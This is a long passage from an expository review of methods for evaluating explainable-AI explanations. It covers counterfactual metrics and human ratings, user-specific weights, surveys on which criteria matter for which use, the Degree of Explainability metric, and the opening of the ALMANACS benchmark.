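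An earlier experiment by the same team gives some reason to suspect that the signs are the wrong way round. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people the same five questions about a model that assesses credit risk. As one would expect, the share of explanations that participants considered detailed enough rose with the number of features, from about 35% with one feature to about 50% with two and 60% with three. But if the later study did reverse its ratings, people found mushroom explanations less adequate in detail when they contained more changes.

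The earlier figures don't settle whether the rating scale was reversed, because they concern loans and combine counterfactuals with two other kinds of explanation. Until this is settled, it would be unwise to design explanations for either dataset around the stated preferences. If the scale wasn't reversed, the trust score's positive correlation would mean that higher scores went with worse ratings. The argument about the change of sign holds either way, because reversing the scale reverses the correlations on both datasets.

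### All 127 combinations

Several metrics together might predict ratings that no single metric can. The relationship between a metric and the ratings might also be too complicated for a correlation to detect. In the credit experiment, for instance, people found explanations with two features most understandable, those with three slightly less so, and those with one least, and a straight line cannot represent this preference for a moderate number.

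Seven metrics can form 127 combinations, counting each metric on its own. The researchers tried all of them with five kinds of predictive model, for each dataset and each rating. They used cross-validation, which means dividing the explanations into five groups, fitting the model to four groups and testing it on the fifth, until every group has served as the test. They measured success by R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

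Always guessing the average gives an R² of 0, and a negative R² means the predictions are worse than that guess. At −1, their squared error is twice that of guessing the average.

The average R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, which did best overall. Predicting the average rating for every explanation, without using the metrics, would usually have been more accurate.

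The researchers give the satisfaction ratings for heart disease as a representative case. Random forests had a positive R² for 95 of the 127 combinations of metrics, but the mean was only 0.07. The best combination used three metrics and reached 0.33, which is probably too high because it is the best of 127 attempts on the same few explanations. The best results declined with more than three or four metrics.

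The decline counts against the habit of reporting as many metrics as possible and assuming that together they capture quality. The extra metrics may still contain useful information, but with so few explanations to learn from, each one makes a model more likely to fit a coincidental pattern. In a larger study, five metrics might predict ratings better than three.

### What 85 explanations can reveal

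The same shortage affects the individual correlations. With 25 to 30 explanations, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to 0.40 to be significant. A study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about a third of the time, so the heart disease results are compatible with a modest relationship between the metrics and the ratings. The significant correlations for the other datasets are probably overestimates, because smaller ones would not have passed the threshold.

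Individual raters agreed little with one another, but this matters less than it did for HotpotQA, because each explanation had about 24 raters instead of five. If a single person's rating had a reliability of 0.1 (where 1 means no noise), the average of 24 ratings would have a reliability of 0.73. Adding explanations would therefore help more than adding raters. Averaging can still hide real differences in what people want, and adding raters would not remove them.

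Using a single generation method may also have weakened the correlations. If the method always produces counterfactuals with few changes, the study cannot show how people react to ones with many changes. The participants were also laypeople, and a cardiologist might judge the heart disease explanations differently.

The study is stronger evidence that these metrics shouldn't be relied on than that they are useless. It has some independent support. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) asked 362 people about suggested changes that would reverse an AI system's decision. People's willingness to accept the changes did not correlate with the size of the changes.

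### Predicting satisfaction from other ratings

Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) appear to have had much more success in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*. Their model predicted people's satisfaction with an R² of about 0.72, even for scenarios it had not seen. They used 30 scenarios and ratings from 196 people, after excluding ten who failed quality checks.

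They, by contrast, predicted satisfaction from seven other ratings *by the same people*. Each participant rated an explanation's feasibility, consistency, completeness, fairness, complexity and understandability, and how much they trusted the suggested changes to bring about the outcome. Feasibility and trust were the strongest predictors. Without these two ratings, R² fell to 0.58.

A program cannot use this model to score a new explanation until people have rated it, and those people could simply be asked whether they were satisfied. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), which introduced the data, reports that nearly all the qualities correlate with one another, probably because people judge an explanation as a whole. Some participants also gave generally high or generally low ratings, so one of a person's ratings is a good predictor of the rest. A high R²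 here therefore shows that people's ratings are related to one another, but the computed metrics failed to predict those ratings, as their negative R² shows.

The results suggest what the computed metrics are missing. In one scenario, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education is told that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. This explanation changes only one feature, so it has the best possible sparsity. Whether the change is feasible depends on her time, money and family, which sparsity does not measure.

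Domnich and colleagues also report that rating patterns varied with participants' medical background and experience of machine learning, but not with age or education. This would support using the receiver's background as an input to a metric. But they tested six characteristics, and the two significant results (p = 0.016 and 0.030) would not remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

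### Giving each user their own weights

Proximity can take the receiver into account if it gives each feature a weight for how hard that person would find it to change:

Weighted proximity = Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this with imaginary loan refusals. In their pilot study, one participant ranked a credit score as the second-easiest of five features to change, while another ranked it as the hardest. Suppose one counterfactual raises the credit score by 10% of its range and another raises income by 15%. If we use these participants' rankings as weights, from 1 for the easiest feature to 5 for the hardest, the comparison looks like this:

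| | Raise credit score | Raise income | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain proximity | 0.10 | 0.15 | Credit score |
| First participant's weights | 0.20 | 0.45 | Credit score |
| Second participant's weights | 0.50 | 0.30 | Income |

The 20 people in the pilot chose between pairs of counterfactuals. In each pair, one option scored better on plain proximity and the other scored better on a version with fixed weights chosen by the researchers. People picked the option with the better plain proximity score about 64% of the time, so these weights predicted their choices less well than using no weights.

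In the main study, 41 people first made 25 choices, from which the researchers estimated each person's weights. In a second session, the participants chose between an option that was better by plain proximity and one that was better by their own weights. They chose the option that was better by their own weights 80% of the time, and only two of the 41 chose the other option in most cases.

This is direct evidence that an indexed metric can match people's choices better than a context-free one. It comes from a small convenience sample, partly recruited through student mailing lists, and the participants never had to carry out the changes they chose. Collecting the weights also took an interview of about an hour per person. The weights don't capture people's preferences fully, because many participants had limits beyond which they rejected any change. One participant would not consider raising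 a credit score above 780, since that would take years of on-time payments.

Using one set of weights for a whole group would be easier, and would fit Schuff and colleagues' idea that similar people share standards of quality. The pairs in the first session offer a rough test, because they contrasted an option favoured by plain proximity with one favoured by weights based on the pilot participants' preferences. Most people chose the option favoured by those weights 40–60% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. People imagining a loan application may be too broad a group to share one set of weights.

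## Two surveys on which qualities matter for which use

The loan study by Choudhury and colleagues gave each person their own weights for the features of an application. Weights can also apply to the qualities of an explanation, such as faithfulness and compactness. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) propose using the same list of qualities for everybody and varying the weights with the use. A benchmark of this kind would calculate the same scores every time, but combine them differently for a developer fixing a bug and an auditor checking for discrimination. The researchers surveyed experts and potential users to find out which qualities matter for which use.

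### Twelve criteria and six uses

Liao and colleagues compiled 12 criteria from earlier lists. The last column of the table shows whether a program can measure each criterion from the model and the explanation, or whether the person receiving the explanation has to be involved. Liao and colleagues treat this distinction as a matter of degree.

| Criterion | A good explanation… | Measurable by a program? |
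|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | is true to how the AI reaches its output | Yes |
| Completeness | covers everything the AI uses, or applies to many outputs | Yes |
| Stability | stays consistent for similar cases | Yes |
| Uncertainty | shows how confident the AI is | Partly |
| Translucence | is open about its own limits | Partly |
| Interactivity | can answer follow-up questions | Partly |
| Compactness | gives only the necessary information | Partly |
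| Comprehensibility | is easy to understand | Needs the explainee |
| Actionability | helps the user decide what to do next | Needs the explainee |
| Coherence | fits what the user already knows | Needs the explainee |
| Novelty | tells the user something new | Needs the explainee |
| Personalisation | suits the user's needs and preferences | Needs the explainee |

A program can only partly measure compactness, because it can count pieces of information but can't identify which ones a person needs. Some criteria also conflict. A more complete explanation is usually less compact, and if a model treats similar cases very differently, a faithful explanation of it can't be stable.

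Liao and colleagues distinguish six uses:

- **Model improvement:** a developer looks for the causes of a model's errors.
- **Capability assessment:** a new user finds out what the system can and cannot do.
- **Decision support:** a user decides whether to follow a recommendation.
- **Adapting control:** a user adjusts the system to work better with their own data or preferences.
- **Domain learning:** a user learns about the subject itself, such as investing.
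- **Model auditing:** someone checks, for example, whether the system complies with the law.

### How the surveys worked

The first survey had 35 participants, mostly researchers, of whom 22 considered themselves very knowledgeable about XAI. Each read about one of five imaginary AI systems, which recommended investments, assessed loan applications, screened job applicants, diagnosed diseases or predicted reoffending. They then imagined using the system for each purpose in turn. In one task, for example, they were investors testing a new system to understand its risks and limitations before deciding whether to use it. For each task, participants rated the importance of each criterion from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important).

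The second survey had 32 crowd workers, after the researchers excluded five who finished in under ten minutes. It covered only the investment system, and all the workers were recruited as owners of financial assets. They first learned the criteria through exercises about film recommendations, and had to get at least half of the exercises right. They skipped model improvement because most had no experience of it.

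The table gives the average ratings, with the experts' first and the crowd workers' second.

| Criterion | Model improvement | Capability assessment | Decision support | Adapting control | Domain learning | Model auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.6 / – | 4.1 / 4.1 | 4.1 / 4.3 | 4.3 / 4.4 | 4.2 / 4.3 | 4.5 / 4.8 |
| Translucence | 4.1 / – | 4.4 / 4.1 | 4.1 / 4.4 | 4.3 / 4.4 | 4.2 / 4.1 | 4.4 / 4.3 |
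| Uncertainty | 4.2 / – | 4.3 / 4.2 | 4.3 / 4.4 | 4.3 / 4.4 | 3.8 / 4.3 | 4.0 / 4.1 |
| Stability | 4.3 / – | 4.0 / 4.1 | 3.8 / 3.9 | 4.0 / 4.2 | 4.2 / 4.4 | 3.8 / 4.1 |
| Interactivity | 3.3 / – | 3.8 / 3.8 | 4.3 / 3.8 | 4.3 / 4.0 | 3.9 / 4.0 | 3.9 / 4.0 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.9 / – | 4.2 / 4.3 | 4.0 / 4.2 | 3.6 / 3.8 | 4.1 / 4.3 | 3.5 / 3.7 |
| Completeness | 3.7 / – | 3.2 / 3.7 | 3.1 / 3.6 | 3.8 / 3.7 | 4.0 / 4.1 | 4.4 / 4.2 |
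| Actionability | 3.5 / – | 3.7 / 3.9 | 3.9 / 4.0 | 3.9 / 4.0 | 3.3 / 3.8 | 3.1 / 3.7 |
| Personalisation | 2.7 / – | 3.6 / 4.3 | 3.4 / 3.8 | 2.9 / 4.1 | 3.6 / 4.1 | 2.6 / 3.2 |
| Coherence | 3.2 / – | 3.5 / 3.8 | 3.2 / 3.7 | 3.5 / 3.7 | 3.0 / 3.7 | 3.0 / 3.6 |
| Compactness | 3.4 / – | 4.0 / 3.1 | 3.3 / 2.8 | 3.3 / 2.8 | 3.6 / 3.6 | 3.0 / 2.6 |
| Novelty | 2.9 / – | 2.5 / 3.0 | 3.2 / 3.2 | 2.9 / 2.9 | 3.2 / 3.1 | 2.4 / 3.1 |

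### What stayed important and what moved

Faithfulness and translucence averaged above 4 for every use in both groups. Uncertainty did too, except that experts rated it 3.8 for domain learning and exactly 4 for auditing. Novelty always ranked at or near the bottom.

The ranking of completeness changed the most between uses. Experts ranked it third for auditing but last for decision support, and crowd workers ranked it third and tenth, respectively. This makes sense, because an auditor needs to know about everything the model uses, while someone considering one recommendation doesn't need to understand the whole system. Comprehensibility was among the top three for capability assessment in both groups, but only seventh for auditing. One expert was willing to accept some loss of faithfulness and completeness in explanations for newcomers.

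A computational benchmark would lack scores for two of the three qualities that people rated highest overall. Faithfulness has many metrics, but Liao and colleagues knew of no established measure of uncertainty communication and describe translucence as under-explored. Compactness is easy to approximate by counting features, but it came second to last when the two groups' ratings were combined.

The statistical support for making the weights depend on the use comes mainly from the expert survey, where the relative ratings of the criteria varied significantly between uses (p = 0.038). The published test statistic corresponds to a far smaller p-value, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint, but the result is significant either way.

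The exact order of the criteria within each use is much less certain. For auditing, faithfulness was clearly ahead of every other criterion in the combined ratings. But six criteria were too close to separate for decision support, and seven were too close for domain learning.

The type of AI system made no significant difference to the experts' ratings, but only about seven experts rated each system, so the survey could easily have missed a difference. If there is no difference, one set of weights for auditing could serve both banks and hospitals.

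### Where experts and crowd workers disagreed

The two groups differed significantly in how they rated the criteria overall (p = 0.002). Crowd workers cared more about personalisation, especially for adapting control, where they rated it 4.1 and experts rated it 2.9. Experts cared more about compactness, rating it 4.0 for capability assessment, compared with 3.1 from crowd workers. For decision support, experts ranked interactivity first and crowd workers ranked it seventh.

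Liao and colleagues suggest that users may want a system to provide a suitable explanation without follow-up questions. They also warn that the experts and crowd workers may have understood the terms differently. An expert may have a good idea of what current technology can do, while a crowd worker who has just learned the word "personalisation" from an exercise about films may imagine something much better.

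The groups did not differ significantly in how the use affected their ratings (p = 0.529). With 67 people in total, this is weak evidence that they agree.

### From ratings to a ranking

Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings to set weights and then adding up the weighted scores. For faithfulness and compactness, the calculation would be:

Score = w₁ × faithfulness + w₂ × compactness

Suppose explanation A lists 20 features with accurate numbers, while explanation B names only two. The scores and weights in this table are invented for illustration.

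| Explanation | Faithfulness | Compactness | Debugging (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | Quick decision (weights 0.4 and 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

A is better for debugging and B for a quick decision, although neither explanation has changed. The weighted sum is an indexed metric, with the use as its index.

If the weights came from the survey's own ratings, B would beat A for both model improvement and decision support. A wins only if faithfulness has more than two-thirds of the weight. Experts rated faithfulness 4.61 and compactness 3.42 for model improvement, which would give faithfulness 57% of the weight. For decision support, the ratings were 4.14 and 3.31, which would give faithfulness 56%. B would win even for auditing, where the crowd workers' ratings would give faithfulness 65%.

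The researchers' own example has the same problem. They expect example-based explanations to suit decision support better than auditing, because such explanations may communicate uncertainty well and be easy to understand, but lack stability and completeness. Suppose an explanation scores 1 on the first two criteria and 0 on the other two. Its average, weighted by the experts' ratings, would be 0.54 for decision support and 0.48 for auditing. The score is higher for decision support, as expected, but the gap is small for such an extreme case.

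This happens because importance ratings don't measure trade-offs. Someone who gives faithfulness a 5 and compactness a 3 hasn't said how much faithfulness they would give up for a shorter explanation, and that amount also depends on how a program scales the two scores. To find usable weights, researchers would need to ask people to choose between explanations that differ by known amounts, much as Choudhury and colleagues did with loan applications.

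A weighted sum can also reward useless explanations. An empty explanation has a faithfulness of 0 and a compactness of 1, so it would score 0.60 for a quick decision and beat A. Dembinsky and colleagues avoid this by treating faithfulness as the foundation of any evaluation and letting the weights of the other criteria vary with the use, even down to zero. A benchmark could follow this advice by requiring a minimum faithfulness score before applying any weights.

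### Opinions about imagined situations

Even precise weights from such surveys would reflect what people think they need. Participants never saw the explanations they were asked to imagine using, and the experts often answered on behalf of other people, such as judges or loan officers. The experiments by Buçinca and colleagues showed that people can prefer explanations that help them less. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that opinions may not match behaviour and advise caution about the numbers. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) instead evaluates explanations by the decisions they improve.

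The six uses also leave out differences between people. A retired teacher and a professional trader who both want help with an investment decision would get the same weights. The researchers chose to focus on purposes but accept that users' characteristics could change the criteria further.

*XAI-Arena* (2026) hints at which criteria might depend most on the person. In this study, language models rated explanations while playing different roles, such as an end user or a data scientist. The role accounted for about 71% of the variation in ratings of simplicity and 60% for clarity, but only 7% for faithfulness. This fits the idea that faithfulness depends less on the reader, but the models may have reproduced stereotypes about what each kind of person finds difficult.

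### Matching computable properties to tasks

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022, later revised) starts from what a program can calculate. It surveys formulas and sorts most computable properties into four groups: faithfulness, robustness (similar to Liao and colleagues' stability), complexity and homogeneity. Homogeneity means that an explanation method works equally well for different groups of people, such as men and women. The list of 12 criteria omits it, although an auditor looking for discrimination would surely want it.

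They hope that if researchers knew which properties a task needs, a program could check for those properties before an expensive user study. They also show that choosing a property is not enough, because different formulas for the same property suit different tasks. Two of the formulas for faithfulness are:

Comprehensiveness = |f(x) − f(x with the named features reset)|

Insufficiency = |f(x) − f(x with all other features reset)|

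Resetting a feature means replacing it with a neutral value. High comprehensiveness is good, and so is low insufficiency.

Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone with high debts or a recent default, and an applicant has both. The model outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. An explanation names only the debts. If the program resets everything except the debts, the model still refuses, so insufficiency is 0, the best possible score. If it resets only the debts, the model again refuses, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible score.

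The explanation correctly gives a sufficient reason for the refusal, but an applicant who pays off the debts because of it will be refused again. Comprehensiveness is therefore the better measure for someone deciding what to change. Subhash and colleagues contrast this kind of user with a scientist studying how proteins interact, who may prefer a long list with some false leads to a short one that misses a discovery. Giving faithfulness a weight of 0.8 determines little until someone has also chosen the formula for measuring it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* recommends reporting that choice and justifying it for the intended use.

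Subhash and colleagues did not test their examples on people. They think only user studies can truly measure human-centred properties, such as how well an explanation fits a user's understanding.

### Testing properties on performance

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), Nofshin, Brown and colleagues tested whether different tasks need explanations with different properties. They created attributions that were sparse (used few features), robust, both or neither, and made each as faithful as possible within those limits. They first used small decision trees in place of users, and this produced 17 predictions about which attributions would work better for which task. They then tested the predictions on 156 people, who answered questions about the health of imaginary aliens so that prior knowledge couldn't help them.

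The clearest result came from a task similar to auditing, in which participants had to detect whether a decision had used a forbidden feature. The most faithful attributions were significantly better than each of the other types. This agrees with the surveys, in which both groups put faithfulness first for auditing.

The other results were weaker. Of the 17 predicted differences, 7 were significant among all participants, and none was significantly reversed. Among the better-performing half of each group, 13 were significant. However, selecting people by their results makes each group look more uniform, and the groups had only about ten people each before this selection.

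The decision trees also predicted that people under time pressure would do best with sparse attributions, which is the assumption behind the quick-decision weights in the example above. Among all participants, none of the predicted differences under time pressure was significant. Among the better half, sparse attributions beat the most faithful ones but not the robust ones.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) examines how much faithfulness people need. In its study, 200 people predicted a simulated AI's decisions from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Less correct explanations reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance. Not every difference in correctness affected understanding, but a weighted sum would give the same credit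 for each 15-point improvement.

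## Degree of Explainability: a proposal for an objective measure

For Liao and colleagues, how much each quality counts depends on what the explanation is used for. Sovrano and Vitali (2023), in *An objective metric for Explainable AI*, take nearly the opposite view, arguing that a program can measure how well a text explains something without asking for anyone's opinion. Their score, the Degree of Explainability (DoX), estimates how fully a text can answer a set of basic questions about its subject.

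Miller's findings may make the idea sound less plausible than it is. Suppose one bank tells a rejected applicant only "high debts", while another sends a page explaining which debts counted, why they matter and how to reduce them. The page contains answers to more questions, whether or not the applicant reads it.

Sovrano and Vitali can still accept the more common view, which *GFGE* (2026) restates, that an explanation depends partly on its recipient. DoX measures explainable information, which they distinguish from explanations. Someone could turn the same explainable information into different explanations for different people.

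### Explaining as answering questions

The measure's philosophical source is Peter Achinstein's 1983 theory of explanation. As Sovrano and Vitali describe it, to explain something is to answer a question with the intention of making someone understand. The theory uses J. L. Austin's distinction between three acts a speaker can perform at once. A bank clerk who explains a refusal by telling a customer "Your debts are too high" utters a sentence (a locutionary act), gives an explanation (an illocutionary act) and may make the customer understand (a perlocutionary act). Achinstein treats explaining as an illocutionary act, so an explanation doesn't have to produce understanding.

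In *Perlocution vs Illocution* (2023), Sovrano and Vitali point out that if only something that produces understanding counts as an explanation, nobody can assess it objectively before it reaches the listener. Defining explanation by the explainer's intention removes that obstacle to measurement.

A program can't observe intentions either, so Sovrano and Vitali look for signs of them in the text. They suggest that someone who wants to be understood will answer other basic questions besides the one asked. For example, someone who replies "I am good" to "How are you doing?" has answered the question without explaining anything. If they add that a journal has just accepted their paper, they have also answered "Why?", and most people would call that an explanation.

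Achinstein himself would not have approved of a score. According to *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021), he refused to define a measure of how pertinent an answer is, because what makes something understandable may depend on a person's interests and background knowledge. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez doubted a general benchmark for much the same reason. Achinstein did accept that rules could help people explain specific things in specific contexts.

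Other philosophers disagree about how widely this argument applies. Matti Sintonen argues that formal models of explanation are bound to fail because explanations inherit the structure of conversations. *Peter Achinstein and the Pragmatic Character of Explanation* defends Carl Hempel's distinction between pragmatic and non-pragmatic explanations against Achinstein. If some explanations are non-pragmatic, an objective measure of them is at least conceivable.

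### Carnap's criteria

Sovrano and Vitali also rely on Rudolf Carnap's work on explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one, as scientists replaced "warm" with temperature. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, and fruitful, which for Carnap meant useful for stating general laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* also lists simplicity, which decides between candidates that satisfy the other criteria.

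DoX applies the first three criteria to texts. A text is similar to its subject if it contains many details about that subject, exact if those details are pertinent answers, and fruitful if people can use the text to build many explanations. Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that their "exactness" differs from Carnap's.

But Carnap's criteria are for judging concepts, so it would be more natural to use them to judge DoX itself as a replacement for the vague idea of explaining well. DoX is exact, because the program always gives the same number for the same text and settings. It is much less clear whether DoX is similar enough to what people mean by a good explanation, and Carnap's criteria can't establish that without evidence.

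### From a text to a number

The calculation has six steps:

1. Choose the aspects, which are the things the text should explain, such as "angina" and "stroke". Someone can list them by hand, or a program can extract them from a description of the subject.
2. Combine each aspect with a set of archetypal questions, such as "Why a stroke?" The basic set is what, who, how, where, when, which, whose and why. A longer set from linguistics includes "instead of what" and "despite what".
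3. Split the text into details, which are short clauses that each give a piece of information.
4. Use a language model to convert every question and detail into a list of numbers, and compare the lists. The more similar they are, the higher the detail's pertinence to the question, from 0 to 1.
5. Discard near-duplicates, and details whose pertinence is below a threshold t.
6. Add up the remaining pertinence scores for each question, then average over all aspects and questions.

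If A is the set of aspects, Q the set of question types and p(d, q, a) the pertinence of detail d to question q about aspect a, the formula is:

Average DoX = Σ p(d, q, a) / (|A| × |Q|)

The sum covers every aspect, every question and every remaining detail about that aspect.

Sovrano and Vitali illustrate this with a sentence about aspirin: it treats pain and reduces inflammation because it inhibits the production of substances called prostaglandins. They use four aspects, two questions and made-up pertinence scores. After the program removes duplicates, these details remain:

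| Aspect | Detail | Why | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | It treats pain and inflammation | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Aspirin | It inhibits prostaglandins | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pain | Aspirin treats it | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Inflammation | Aspirin reduces it | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Prostaglandins | Aspirin inhibits them | 0.6 | 0.8 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the details about pain and inflammation don't count. The "why" scores add up to 2.0 and the "how" scores to 2.2, so the average DoX is 4.2 / (4 × 2) = 0.525. With a threshold of 0.15, which the researchers use in their experiments, every detail counts and the score rises to 0.7.

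### Two systems and 192 people

The researchers tested DoX on two systems. One decides on loan applications and lists the factors that would have to change for a different decision. The other estimates a patient's risk of heart disease and shows how much each measurement contributed. In the first experiment, they compared each system's screen with and without its explanation. In the second, they compared the full screen with a version that added dozens of web pages about credit or heart disease. They calculated every score with two language models, MiniLM and the Universal Sentence Encoder.

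| Experiment | Text | MiniLM | Universal Sentence Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Loans, without explanation | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| First | Loans, with explanation | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| First | Heart disease, without explanation | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| First | Heart disease, with explanation | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Second | Loans, with explanation | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Second | Loans, with added web pages | 7.45 | 6.41 |
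| Second | Heart disease, with explanation | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Second | Heart disease, with added web pages | 8.65 | 9.03 |

The first experiment shows little more than that the program works. The aspects were exactly what the systems' outputs and explanations describe, so deleting the explanations was bound to lower the scores.

The second experiment used quiz results from two earlier studies. In the loan study, 103 people recruited online answered seven questions, five of which needed information missing from the basic screen. In the heart disease study, 89 university students answered 18 questions, 15 of which needed such information. Some students saw only the basic screen, while others had the extra material as a document of more than 50 pages or through one of two interactive tools. On the questions that needed more than the basic screen, people with the extra material did significantly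 better in every comparison (p-values from 0.0002 to 0.02).

A higher DoX therefore went with better performance, but the test was easy. The researchers took the aspects from the quizzes and compared a screen that lacked the answers with a collection of pages that contained them. The two DoX scores differed at least fifteenfold with either language model. This doesn't show whether DoX can distinguish a good explanation from a slightly better one, which a benchmark would usually have to do.

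Sovrano and Vitali also correlated DoX with the quiz scores directly. The correlations were between 0.55 and 0.63, depending on the method, and none was significant. The p-values match those of a correlation over four data points, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.9 would not be significant. Their statement that the experiments "clearly and undoubtedly" confirm that DoX measures explainability is much too strong.

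Elsewhere in the paper, they are more careful and recommend DoX as an early test that can't fully replace user studies. A low score is a bad sign because people can't learn from a text what it doesn't contain, but a high score is weaker evidence that the text explains well. In *Perlocution vs Illocution*, they report that the interactive tools were more usable than the other versions, although the long document had exactly the same DoX as the tools.

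The paper presents this as an advantage because DoX separates the content from the way an interface presents it. It also cites Buçinca and colleagues as a reason to distrust users' ratings. But Buçinca and colleagues found the problem with ratings by measuring how well people performed, which DoX doesn't do.

### What someone has to choose

Sovrano and Vitali call a measurement objective if it doesn't rely on subjective opinions. The calculation itself doesn't, but someone has to choose the aspects first, and that choice can change the score a lot. In their own results, the heart disease screen with its explanation scored 0.79 on MiniLM when the aspects came from the system's own outputs, and 0.17 when they came from the quiz.

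The choice of aspects can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second text about aspirin scores 1 for pain, 1 for inflammation and 0 for the other two aspects. Its average of 0.5 is slightly below the first text's 0.525. But for a patient who only wants to know about pain and inflammation, the second text scores 1 and the first scores 0. DoX is therefore a metric indexed by the list of aspects.

The researchers accept that "why" is probably the most important question in XAI, but they weight all questions equally because they think deciding which matters most is somewhat subjective. Equal weighting is also a choice, and it makes an answer to "whose?" count as much as an answer to "why?". An archetypal question such as "Why a fly?" also leaves out the explainee's foil.

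The choice of language model affects how the questions score relative to each other, as well as the size of the scores. For the loan system's explanation in the first experiment, "why" scored 0.84 and "whose" 0.77 with MiniLM. An explanation of a loan decision seems unlikely to answer these two questions almost equally well, so the scores may reflect that the text is about loans more than whether it answers each question. The Universal Sentence Encoder separated the questions more clearly, but "when" scored 0.67 and "why" only 0.41. With both models, adding explanations or web pages did raise the score, and Sovrano and Vitali expect models that do similarly well on standard tests to give proportionally similar scores.

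### False answers, long answers and heat maps

DoX can't detect a false answer. If we changed the sentence about aspirin to say that the drug *increases* the production of prostaglandins, the sentence would be false but still a pertinent answer to "How does aspirin work?" Sovrano and Vitali say they assume the text is correct because truth and explainability are different properties, and that DoX should always accompany a measure of correctness. For an explanation of an AI model, that measure is a faithfulness metric, which has the problems already described.

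It also tends to favor longer texts. The formula adds up details, so a relevant new detail usually raises the score, which has no maximum. The researchers considered taking an average instead, but thought it would make texts of different lengths impossible to compare. Effective complexity, by contrast, tends to favor shorter explanations.

DoX scores text, so a heat map has to be described in words first. Sovrano and Vitali call DoX model-agnostic on the assumption that people can describe any explanation in ordinary language, and they converted the images in their own systems to text before scoring them. After conversion, DoX could compare a heat map with a counterfactual or a written explanation, which Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez thought no single implementation of a metric could do. But DoX would then be scoring the description rather than the heat map. "The model looked at the ears"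 and a full paragraph about the same heat map would get different scores, and a viewer might notice something that neither mentions.

### A measure for lawyers

The best reply to the problem of choosing aspects is that they are sometimes specified by law. Sovrano and Vitali cite a legal analysis by Bibal and colleagues, according to which companies in the European Union that fully automate decisions should at least explain the main features behind a decision, all the features the AI processes, the decision itself and the underlying model. An inspector could turn each requirement into a list of aspects and apply it to every company. Someone would still have to decide what score is high enough, which Sovrano and Vitali leave to future work.

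*Perlocution vs Illocution* goes further and says that the criteria for evaluating explanations must depend on context. It recommends measures like DoX for law, where the depth and breadth of the information matter most, and user tests for education, where an explanation has to work for a particular learner. On this account, DoX is not a general benchmark in the sense of one score for every purpose.

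*An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation* (Sovrano, Lognoul and Bacchelli, 2023) tried using DoX to check legal compliance. An EU regulation requires online platforms to explain how they rank products or websites. Three legal experts, one of them a co-author, checked the documentation of six platforms against a list of 17 or 19 questions. The researchers then built a tool that retrieves relevant passages, uses GPT-4 to turn them into a yes-or-no answer, and uses DoX to score how well the answer explains.

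The tool's yes-or-no answers agreed with the experts 63.9% of the time. Always answering "yes" would have agreed 39.8% of the time, so always answering "no" would have agreed about 60% of the time, only about 4 percentage points less than the tool. The tool's answers come from GPT-4, however, so they are not evidence about DoX.

The scores themselves did better. A question that the experts considered answered scored higher than one they did not roughly three times out of four. This held for DoX, for the pertinence of the best passage, and for their product, which did best. This result is probably the strongest evidence for DoX so far, although pertinence alone came close to the combined score.

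The researchers also asked 134 laypeople to rate the documentation of Tripadvisor and Booking on four of the questions. Only 55 of them spent more than five minutes reading it, which is a reason to be wary of any score that favours long texts. Both the experts and the laypeople thought that Tripadvisor explained its ranking system better, but that Booking gave better advice on how to move up the ranking. A hotel owner who wants to rank higher would therefore learn more from Booking, even though the experts gave Tripadvisor a higher average over all the questions (2.6 out of 5, against 1.7).

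## ALMANACS: a language model in place of the human reader

DoX scores a text without any reader. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) instead accept that quality depends on the reader, and use a language model as the reader. *ALMANACS* is a benchmark in which GPT-4 reads explanations of another language model's answers and then predicts that model's answers to new questions. It measures simulatability, as Colin and colleagues did with people, but without recruiting participants. ALMANACS is therefore an indexed metric with a fixed receiver and task.

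### From a scenario to a prediction

The benchmark covers 12 topics related to AI safety, such as hiring decisions, harmful requests, moral dilemmas and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes several hundred templates for each topic. A template is a short scenario that ends in a yes-or-no question and has five placeholders, each with 15 possible values. The researchers keep the 15 templates per topic that make prediction hardest.
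2. A program fills in the placeholders to create 500 training questions and 50 test questions per template. It holds some values back from training, so the test questions contain new phrases as well as new combinations of old ones.
3. The model to be explained answers every question, and the program records the probability it gives to "yes".
4. An explanation method produces an explanation for each training answer.
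5. For each test question, GPT-4 receives the ten most similar training questions from the same template, with the model's answers and the explanations. It then predicts the probability that the model will say yes.
6. As a control, GPT-4 makes the same predictions from the questions and answers alone.

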